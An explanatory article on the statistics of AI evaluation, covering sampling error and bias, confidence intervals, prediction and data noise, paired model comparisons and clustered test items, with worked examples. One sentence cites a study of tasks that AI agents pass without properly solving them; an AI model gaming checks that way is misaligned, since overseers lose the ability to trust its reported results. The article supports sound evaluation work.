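# Why the same AI model scores differently on different test sets, and what a single evaluation can show

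## What one test score is taken to show

Evaluators measure an AI model's accuracy by running it on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The same model can score very differently on different sets of cases. The company Workado sold a text detector as over 98 percent accurate at telling human writing from AI writing, but the model inside it recognised only about 53 percent of AI-written text outside academic writing, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

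A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples, and the developer then freezes those numbers. To measure how well the model works, an evaluator gives it a test set, a collection of cases (or items) for which someone has already written down the right answers. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that gets 430 of 500 questions right, which is an accuracy of 86 percent on those 500 questions.

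Accuracy counts all kinds of mistakes together. Workado's 53 percent is only the share of AI-written texts that the model identified correctly. On a mix of human and AI texts from outside academia, the same model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

Hardly anybody cares about the 500 questions for their own sake. A hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays wants to know how it will do on the hospital's own patients next year. All the cases that a model will meet where somebody means to deploy it make up its population of use. Buyers, auditors and regulators have to judge claims about that population from evidence about a test set, and anyone in that position is a verifier. Model verification, in this sense, means checking a claim about performance by testing the model. (Computer scientists also use "verification" for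 a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is a different activity.)

### Too few people, or the wrong people

A test score is an estimate from a sample, so it can be wrong in the same ways as an opinion poll. A pollster who phones twenty people at random in an evenly split country may happen to reach fourteen supporters of one party. The method is sound, but the sample is too small, and the next twenty people could as easily lean the other way. If the pollster instead questions 20,000 people at that party's rallies, the sample is biased, and more interviews at more rallies would make the result more consistent without correcting it.

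The small poll suffers from sampling error: the chance difference between the result for a random sample and the result for the whole population, which shrinks as the sample grows. The rally poll suffers from sampling bias, a systematic difference that comes from how the pollster selected people, and which does not shrink. Both can be present in one score. Imagine drawing test sets over and over by the same procedure and averaging the model's scores on them. Then

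score − accuracy in use = (score − average score) + (average score − accuracy in use)

or, in words, error = chance part + systematic part. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in use, test sets of a certain kind give it 90 percent on average, and one such set happens to give it 88. The error of +8 points consists of a chance part of −2 and a systematic part of +10. The verifier sees only the 88. Testing again on fresh sets from the same source would give her a good idea of how large the chance part tends to be, and no idea at all of the 10.

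Statisticians could examine both parts in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States because, unusually, there were official counts to check the results against. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. By mid-May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was off by 4.2 points. The panel's 95 percent confidence intervals (ranges computed so that, over repeated sampling, they contain the true value 95 percent of the time) included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and they missed the official figure. Part of the reason is that people whose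 education ended at high school made up 21 percent of the weighted Facebook sample but 39 percent of the adult population. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have given.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) reproduced this effect deliberately in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used a dataset of conversations in which users had graded every reply from a language model, so the true average grade was known. They then drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others. Something similar can happen when a company grades mainly the conversations that drew a complaint. The bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true average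 far less than 95 percent of the time.

### Three accuracies

Even without bias, one score can be used to measure different things. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions of one benchmark, a standard test that many developers use. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

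Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in what changes when the experiment is repeated. For benchmark accuracy, the questions stay the same, and the score varies only because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, which is called prediction noise. For generalized accuracy, the questions are new each time, so the score also varies with which questions are chosen, which is called data noise. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables of data and on problems asking whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Rerunning the same table questions should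 therefore give a fairly steady score, while using new ones could change it more.

Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider for this reason. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on these questions, but the data don't establish which is better at questions of this kind. An evaluator who reports one accuracy with one interval has to state which quantity it refers to, or readers can't interpret the interval.

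A verifier usually wants a third quantity, accuracy in the population of use. Generalized accuracy extends only to questions like the ones in the test. If the test consists of abstracts of scholarly articles, generalized accuracy covers only more such abstracts, while somebody buying a detector for marketing copy needs its accuracy on marketing copy. The two accuracies are equal when the test questions and the cases in use have the same mix, or when the model happens to do equally well on both. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter makes the related point that larger item pools and tighter intervals improve the estimate for the benchmark's own kind of question but do nothing to support inferences from test items to a general ability or to deployment.

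The third quantity, accuracy in use, can sometimes be measured directly. A company with a model already in service can pay people to grade a random sample of its live cases, which gives the model's accuracy for the period sampled. A verifier who has to decide before deployment often has a score on somebody else's test, and needs an argument for why that score supports a verdict.

### The argument from score to verdict

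The argument is that because the model scored 86 percent on this test, it will be correct about 86 percent of the time in use. It depends on six premises.

1. Size: the test set has enough cases that luck cannot account for much of the score.
2. Independence: each case is separate evidence, and not a near-repeat of another case in the set.
3. Selection: a case's chance of inclusion did not depend on whether the model gets it right.
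4. Population: the cases come from where people will use the model.
5. Freshness: nobody chose or trained the model, or chose the test, with these answers in view.
6. Same system: the model, the settings and the answer key in the test are right, and are the ones that will be in use.

The chance part of the error depends on the number of questions and how independent they are. A thousand questions made by wording fifty questions twenty ways provide much less evidence than a thousand independent questions. Systematic error arises when the premises about selection, population or freshness fail. Survey statisticians would call a failure of the population premise coverage error, which *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) traces to a mismatch between the target population and the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn.

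The premises can fail separately. A test set may come from the right hospital but include only the scans that a doctor thought worth a second look. A random sample of last year's cases is a poor test if the developer trained on those cases. The premises can also fail together, as in RVL-CDIP, the standard test for sorting scanned documents into types such as letters, invoices and memos. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 35 percent of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, which is a failure of freshness. All its pages come from tobacco litigation files and none is later than 2006, so the population premise also fails for almost any present-day office. In addition, about one label in ten is wrong.

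### The same system, marked correctly

Wrong labels fall under the sixth premise, which is unrelated to sampling. Two evaluators can run the same model on the same test set and report different scores, because a score also depends on the wording of the instructions, the software around the model, the company whose servers run it, and which answers count as correct.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests itself, has examined these factors one by one. Prompts matter less than they used to, at least on simple tests. With different instructions and randomness settings, one open model averaged between 74 and 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, but a spread of that size also occurs by chance when the settings stay the same. The software around the model, called the scaffold, matters much more when the model has to carry out a task rather than answer a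 question. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes faults in real programs, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models.

A model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI got different scores from different hosts for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and in this experiment a failed request counted as a wrong answer. At one host, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached the model, so it performed alike on low, medium and high. A buyer who uses such a host will get the model as that host runs it, regardless of how it scored on the developer's own servers.

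Other software used with a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. RVL-CDIP consists of page images, so a model that works with text needs a separate program to read them first. When Larson and Leach changed only that program and kept the model's design fixed, accuracy changed by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Successive versions of one leading model family had differed by 0.19 to 0.82 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, accordingly recommends a test set-up as close as practical to the conditions of use in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

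When a test has no fixed answer key, somebody has to judge the answers, often another AI model, and the score depends partly on the judge's instructions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes that three commercial AI products had written from medical consultations. They had the same model review 1,295 suspected errors twice, with the same evidence each time. It confirmed 9.3 percent of them under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. Adding more cases does not remove this effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows by simulation that the usual confidence intervals become less trustworthy as the number of items grows, because they narrow while the variation from the choice of prompt and judge stays the same size.

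A fixed answer key doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and put the rate of wrong labels at about 10.5 percent. If the test pages are typical, a model that classified every page correctly would score only about 90 percent against this key. The best published score is 98.8 percent. The leading model must therefore match the key on most of the pages where the key is wrong. It can do this because the training labels contain the same mistakes, and the mistakes follow patterns. For example, 84 percent of the pages that the reviewers moved out of the letter category were memos.

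This also makes it hard to guess how far a corrected key will move a score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, using new labels from people who had re-examined the pictures. When the new labels counted as correct alongside the old ones, the best model rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. A stricter rule counted only objects that people had found in the picture, and left out pictures with no valid object. Under that rule the model went from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. It gained credit for right answers that the old key had marked wrong, but lost nearly as much for naming objects that were not there.

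## Chance differences between test sets of the same kind

Even when the answer key is correct and the cases are chosen at random, the same model will usually score differently on two test sets, because one happens to contain more cases that the model gets wrong. The premise of size is that the test set has enough cases to keep these chance differences small. A short calculation gives the number needed.

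Suppose a model is right on a share p of the cases in the population of use. Pick one case at random and write down 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. Over many picks these numbers average p. A share p of them lie at a distance of 1 − p from that average, and the rest at a distance of p, so their variance (the average squared distance) is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Now pick n cases independently. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the count of right answers has variance n × p(1 − p). Accuracy is the count divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical gap between the score on a random test set and the accuracy in the population:

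standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If n is large, the scores from repeated test sets form a bell curve around p, a result called the central limit theorem (CLT). About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Since p is unknown, the observed score replaces it in the standard error formula.

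If a model gets 82 of 100 cases right, its score has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 74 to 90 percent, so the result is consistent with both a mediocre product and a rather good one. A larger test would narrow the interval.

| Test cases | Standard error | 95% interval for a score of 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 points | 74.5% to 89.5% |
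| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 79.6% to 84.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 81.2% to 82.8% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 random scans give about as good an estimate for a hospital chain with ten million scans as for one with a hundred thousand. The formula does assume that the cases are independent. When questions share a source, such as one reading passage, evaluators need to use the clustered standard error instead.

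### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual confidence interval is unreliable when the test is small or the score is close to 0 or 100 percent, because its formula uses the observed score in place of the true accuracy, p. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent will get every question right on a 20-question test about 36 percent of the time. When that happens, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 percent, which excludes the true accuracy.

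Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that on a real test of 20 questions about using software tools, some of the usual confidence intervals collapsed to a point and others extended past the possible range of scores. They also used simulation to measure how often the intervals contain the true accuracy. They chose 100 true accuracies at random and generated 200 test results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and on smaller tests they did so less often.

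Tests of this size are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a test of machine-learning skill made up of 75 competitions. A large benchmark also becomes several small ones when someone reports its categories separately.

The standard fix is the Wilson interval, which still uses the bell curve but doesn't assume that the observed score is the true accuracy. For each possible accuracy p, it calculates the standard error that would apply if p were the true accuracy, and includes p in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors of p. A perfect score on 20 questions gives an interval from 83.9 to 100 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the middle of the Wilson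 interval is the score after adding about four imaginary cases, half of them right and half wrong. With 30 cases and a score of 88 percent, the usual interval is 76.3 to 99.6 percent, and the Wilson interval is 71.9 to 95.5 percent.

One common alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities for counts of right answers instead of the bell curve. It contains the true accuracy at least 95 percent of the time but is usually wider than necessary. For 20 right answers out of 20, it starts at 83.2 percent. Another common alternative is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely and updates on the results. After s right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow the Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. The interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution, or 83.9 to 99.9 percent for 20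 out of 20.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also chose Wilson for single right-or-wrong scores, after simulating tests of 15 to 100 items. For tests of this size, Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test's own questions. For a score of 82 out of 100, Wilson gives 73.3 to 88.3 percent, about a percentage point lower at each end than the usual interval. With thousands of cases, the choice of interval hardly matters. In a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

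Perfect scores matter most when failures are rare and costly. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent cases and sees no dangerous error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. No errors in 300 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 errors in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of tasks that AI agents pass without properly solving them, reports many rates close to zero. It uses Wilson intervals because the usual ones have zero width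 when the count is zero.

### Which questions, and which answers

So far the only luck has been in the choice of cases, which is data noise. Language models add prediction noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting question i right, and p the average of these chances. Then

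p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

or total variance = data noise + prediction noise. Data noise is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. Prediction noise is large when the model often wavers on a single question.

Rerunning a test reveals only prediction noise, and misses the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A model that is always right on half of all questions and always wrong on the other half has an accuracy of 50 percent, as does a model with an even chance on every question. Both have a total variance of 0.25 and, on 100 random questions, a standard error of 5 points. If an evaluator reruns the same 100 questions, the first model gets exactly the same score, while the second model's score typically moves by 5 points. With 100 new questions, both scores would typically move by about that much. An evaluator who relied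 on reruns would therefore wrongly take the first model's score to be exact.

Wang finds this mistake in the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. The same problem affects training curves, which are graphs of a model's score as training proceeds. Every point on such a graph comes from the same questions, so a steady lead is less convincing than it looks.

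Reruns can still make a score more precise, up to a limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chances pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6. Averaging K answers to each question divides the prediction noise by K but does not change the data noise. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

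On real tests, reruns can help much less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, under two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80 percent of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by only 14 percent for the median model, and by 23 percent for the model whose results varied most. Zhou and colleagues also show that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate cases gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

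Miller advises against trying to reduce prediction noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a true-or-false question that the model would get right 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it would get right 40 percent of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. If the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, this removes all the prediction noise but triples the data noise, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no smaller. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, where prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed similar. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated reasoning tests at a temperature of zero and found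 that runs could still differ.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A buyer often wants to know which of two models is better, and for this there is a cheap way to reduce the noise. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A gets 60 right and B gets 50. If the evaluator treats the scores as separate measurements, their variances add, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is

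√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) = 7.0 points

A gap is conventionally called significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time between equally good models. Here the threshold is 13.7 points, which is 1.96 times the gap's standard error, so the 10-point lead isn't significant.

To pair the results, the evaluator lines up the answers question by question and subtracts B's mark from A's. Say both models are right on 45 questions and both are wrong on 35, which gives 80 differences of zero. A alone is right on 15 questions (+1 each) and B alone on 5 (−1 each). The average difference is still 10 points, but its standard error now comes from the spread of the differences themselves:

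√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/100) = 4.4 points

The threshold falls to 8.5 points, so the same lead is significant. It falls because the models agree on 80 questions, which were easy for both or hard for both, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. In general, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two models' results rise and fall together. The sign test, an older method, gives the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 15 to 5 or more lopsided would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

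Wang works out the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with typical models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
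| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Either method alone helps only moderately. Pairing removes most of the data noise and leaves the prediction noise, while averaging does the reverse.

To see whether this holds more widely, Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models with question-by-question results on many tests, more than 100,000 pairs. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Readers can use this to check published rankings quickly. For example, on a 500-question test where models score around 80 percent, a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. Wang also found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually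 less than half of that from prediction noise.

This is compatible with the 14 percent that Zhou and colleagues found, because their figure concerns the score of one model. Differences in difficulty between questions affect that score in full, and reruns can't reduce them. Pairing removes most of those differences, and what remains is largely the kind of noise that reruns reduce. Zhou and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, whereas Wang found prediction noise dominant mainly between 0.7 and 1. Pairing doesn't make up for a short test, either. With 99 problems, five runs and paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

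Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. An evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between two models, if their scores are moderately correlated and there is no prediction noise. With 198 questions and substantial prediction noise, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

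On short tests, confidence intervals for paired comparisons need the same care as those for single scores. Wang considers the bell curve adequate above about 100 questions, but Bowyer and colleagues would dispute that. They propose a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's simulations an adjusted formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases.

Pairing also requires each model's answer to each question. A buyer who has only two published percentages must use the wider, unpaired interval, which is why Wang wants leaderboards to release question-level results. Pairing does not make either model's own accuracy more certain. A can be clearly better than B even though the interval for A's accuracy still runs from 50 to 70 percent.

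A statistically significant gap may also make little practical difference. Wang imagines one model that is right 60 percent of the time on every true-or-false question and another that is right 61 percent of the time. Enough reruns will show that the second is better. But if a user asks either model the same question many times and takes the majority answer, that answer will almost always be right.

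### The same questions or new ones

The right interval therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Keller and colleagues worked out intervals for two quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual test Global-MMLU Lite. The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, and collecting more answers per question can narrow it. The interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it allows for variation in the choice of questions, which is fixed in that case.

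In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher, because every rerun will give the same scores. But a score near 50 typically moves by 5 points on a new set of 100 questions. If the two models' successes are unrelated, a lead of 2 is no evidence that B is better at questions of this kind.

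Keller and colleagues also tried a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, every language model has an ability and every question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions and estimates them together with the abilities. On GPQA-Diamond it gave about the same accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also estimated how hard each question was, which an evaluator can use to look for faulty questions. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulties.

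This method requires more assumptions, about how ability and difficulty combine and how difficulty varies across questions. Keller and colleagues point out that the method provides some ways to check them, and claim the gain in precision only when the model is well specified. Buran and Čadek give a reason to take that condition seriously in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, where they report that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple formula for right-or-wrong answers predicts, especially when models carry out tasks as agents. On a mathematics competition and a test of tool use, a model of ability and difficulty fitted much better once they added a parameter for the extra variation. Where such variation exists, an interval that ignores it will be too narrow.

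Some researchers object to putting error bars on test scores because everybody runs the same fixed questions, so in their view there is no sample. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing models that screen papers for literature reviews, calls sampling error "meaningless" in one common situation, where the evaluator has the right answer and the model's answer for every abstract in a review, because those abstracts are the complete population.

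For benchmark accuracy, the objection is mostly right. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed questions as the proper target when someone reports a result on a published benchmark, compares two models on it, or audits a fixed collection of items. Even then, the score needs a confidence interval to account for random variation in the model's answers, unless the model gives the same answer to a question every time.

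The objection fails for almost any other purpose, because the questions are meant to represent more than themselves. Miller treats them as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible questions, so the score estimates the underlying skill. Wang allows exceptions when the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or a famous unsolved problem. A model that solves an important open problem has shown something with that one result, since its chance of success beforehand was close to zero. A hospital's future scans fit neither exception, so the interval should include the chance variation from the choice of the developer's test cases.

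The reply has its own weakness, because hardly anyone draws benchmark questions at random. Zhou and colleagues took the newest public problems from one website, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a sample from a wider population. Even their wider interval covers only the chance variation from drawing similar problems, and a buyer's programmers may give the model quite different ones.

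## Test items that share a source

In the formulas for sampling error, every test case counts as separate evidence. But many test sets consist of clusters, which are groups of items with a common source, such as one template, one code repository or one hospital. Suppose a template asks how long two taps take to fill a tank, and its ten variants differ only in the names and numbers. A model will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned the method. An evaluator who has seen the results for two or three variants can guess the rest, so the remaining variants add little information. A hundred scans from one hospital have a milder form of the same problem. They come from the same few machines and local patients, so a model that performs badly on images from one of those machines will fail on many scans.

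### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the marks within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

When ρ is 0, items from the same cluster are no more alike than any other items, and when ρ is 1, every item in a cluster gets the same mark.

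The effect on a score follows from adding up variances. Let each mark have variance σ² and each cluster contain m items. Two marks from the same cluster have a covariance of ρσ², and a cluster contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different items, so the number of right answers in one cluster has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent items it would be mσ². The clusters are independent of one another, so the same factor carries over to the variance of the whole score. Survey statisticians call it the design effect:

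design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of items is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score. It equals the actual number of items divided by the design effect. If a test has 100 problems made from 10 templates, with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.74 between results on variants of the same template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 and the effective number is about 13. The standard error is 2.77 times (the square root of 7.66) what it would be with 100 independent problems. For a score of 82 out of 100, the Wilson interval widens from 73 to 88 percent with independent problems to 55 to 94 percent with an effective number of 13.

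Writing more variants hardly helps, so the evaluator needs more templates. However many variants each template has, the effective number of items can't exceed 13.5, the number of templates divided by ρ.

A weak correlation can do as much damage if the clusters are large. With a correlation of only 0.05 between scans from the same hospital, a hundred scans from one hospital would be worth about 17 scans from different hospitals. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), explains that ignoring clusters causes larger errors when the clusters are large, even if the correlations are very small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the question-by-question results of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median correlation of the differences within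 a subject was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair it reached 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mostly from particular subjects. Comparing models question by question therefore doesn't remove the problem, although estimates from only 14 clusters are uncertain.

Whether a cluster matters depends on which cases the model will be used on. Anglin asks whether anyone will apply the model beyond the sources in the test. A hospital that tests a model on a random sample of its own scans, for its own use, can treat those scans as independent cases. The design effect applies when the hospital's scans have to represent those of other hospitals, which may differ a good deal.

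Clusters are also common in safety testing, where prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer to 300 prompts, but the prompts form 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The design effect is 5.5, so the 300 prompts are worth about 55 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The paper describes using the smaller number in this way as a rough approximation, and recommends a model in which each family has its own failure rate.

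Several answers to one prompt form a cluster too. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses counted as more harmful. The card doesn't give the total number of such responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

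### The same number of problems from fewer sources

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how clustering affects real scores. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu used 250 templates, based on 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty, with 20 variants per template. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered each of these 5,000 problems 64 times. Qiu then drew 1,000 tests from the pool for each of four designs, using 16 of the model's answers to each problem. Every test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty levels, and the designs differed only in the number of templates.

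| Templates × variants | Effective number at ρ = 0.74 | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Ordinary 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 2.65 points | 99% of draws |
| 50 × 2 | 57 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 25 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 13 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The true score here is the model's score on the whole pool. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, because its formula doesn't account for where the problems came from. When the test used ten templates, the interval missed the true score about half the time. Qiu concludes that a gap of 10 points or more between two candidate models can be noise on such a test.

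The spread grew by a factor of 3.5 between the first row and the last, more than the 2.77 that the formula gives. The discrepancy comes from the first row, where each test uses 100 of the 250 available templates. Any two such tests overlap, so their scores vary less than they would with an unlimited supply of templates. This is also why the ordinary interval's coverage was above 95 percent in that row. The last row agrees well with the formula. The ordinary standard error there was about 3.4 points, and 2.77 times that is 9.4, against a measured spread of 9.2.

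Code repositories were much weaker clusters than templates. Qiu used published task-by-task results from 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 repositories. For the median system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4 percent of the variance in outcomes. This is plausible because two faults in the same program may have little in common, while two variants of a template are nearly the same problem. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a spread of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the spread was 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one repository, the ordinary interval contained the true score 83 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than drawing at random, because each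 test then covered most of the repositories that had enough tasks.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has the marks and knows which items belong together can estimate the effect of clustering without working out ρ. Miller proposed doing this for language models with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from each mark, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. Then

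clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) / n

If the marks within a cluster are unrelated, their positive and negative deviations largely cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the marks in each cluster all agree, the deviations add up, and each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large.

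A simpler method is to average the marks within each cluster and treat the averages as the data. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of industrial maintenance with 5,180 questions generated from 118 expert rules. If each model had been equally good at every rule, its accuracy would have varied by about 7 points from rule to rule by chance, but the actual variation averaged 22 points. Intervals based on rules were 3.2 times as wide as intervals based on questions. The difference between the two best models wasn't significant by either method. Equally good models would differ by at least as much 15 percent of the time when each question counts separately, and 51 percent of the time when each rule does.

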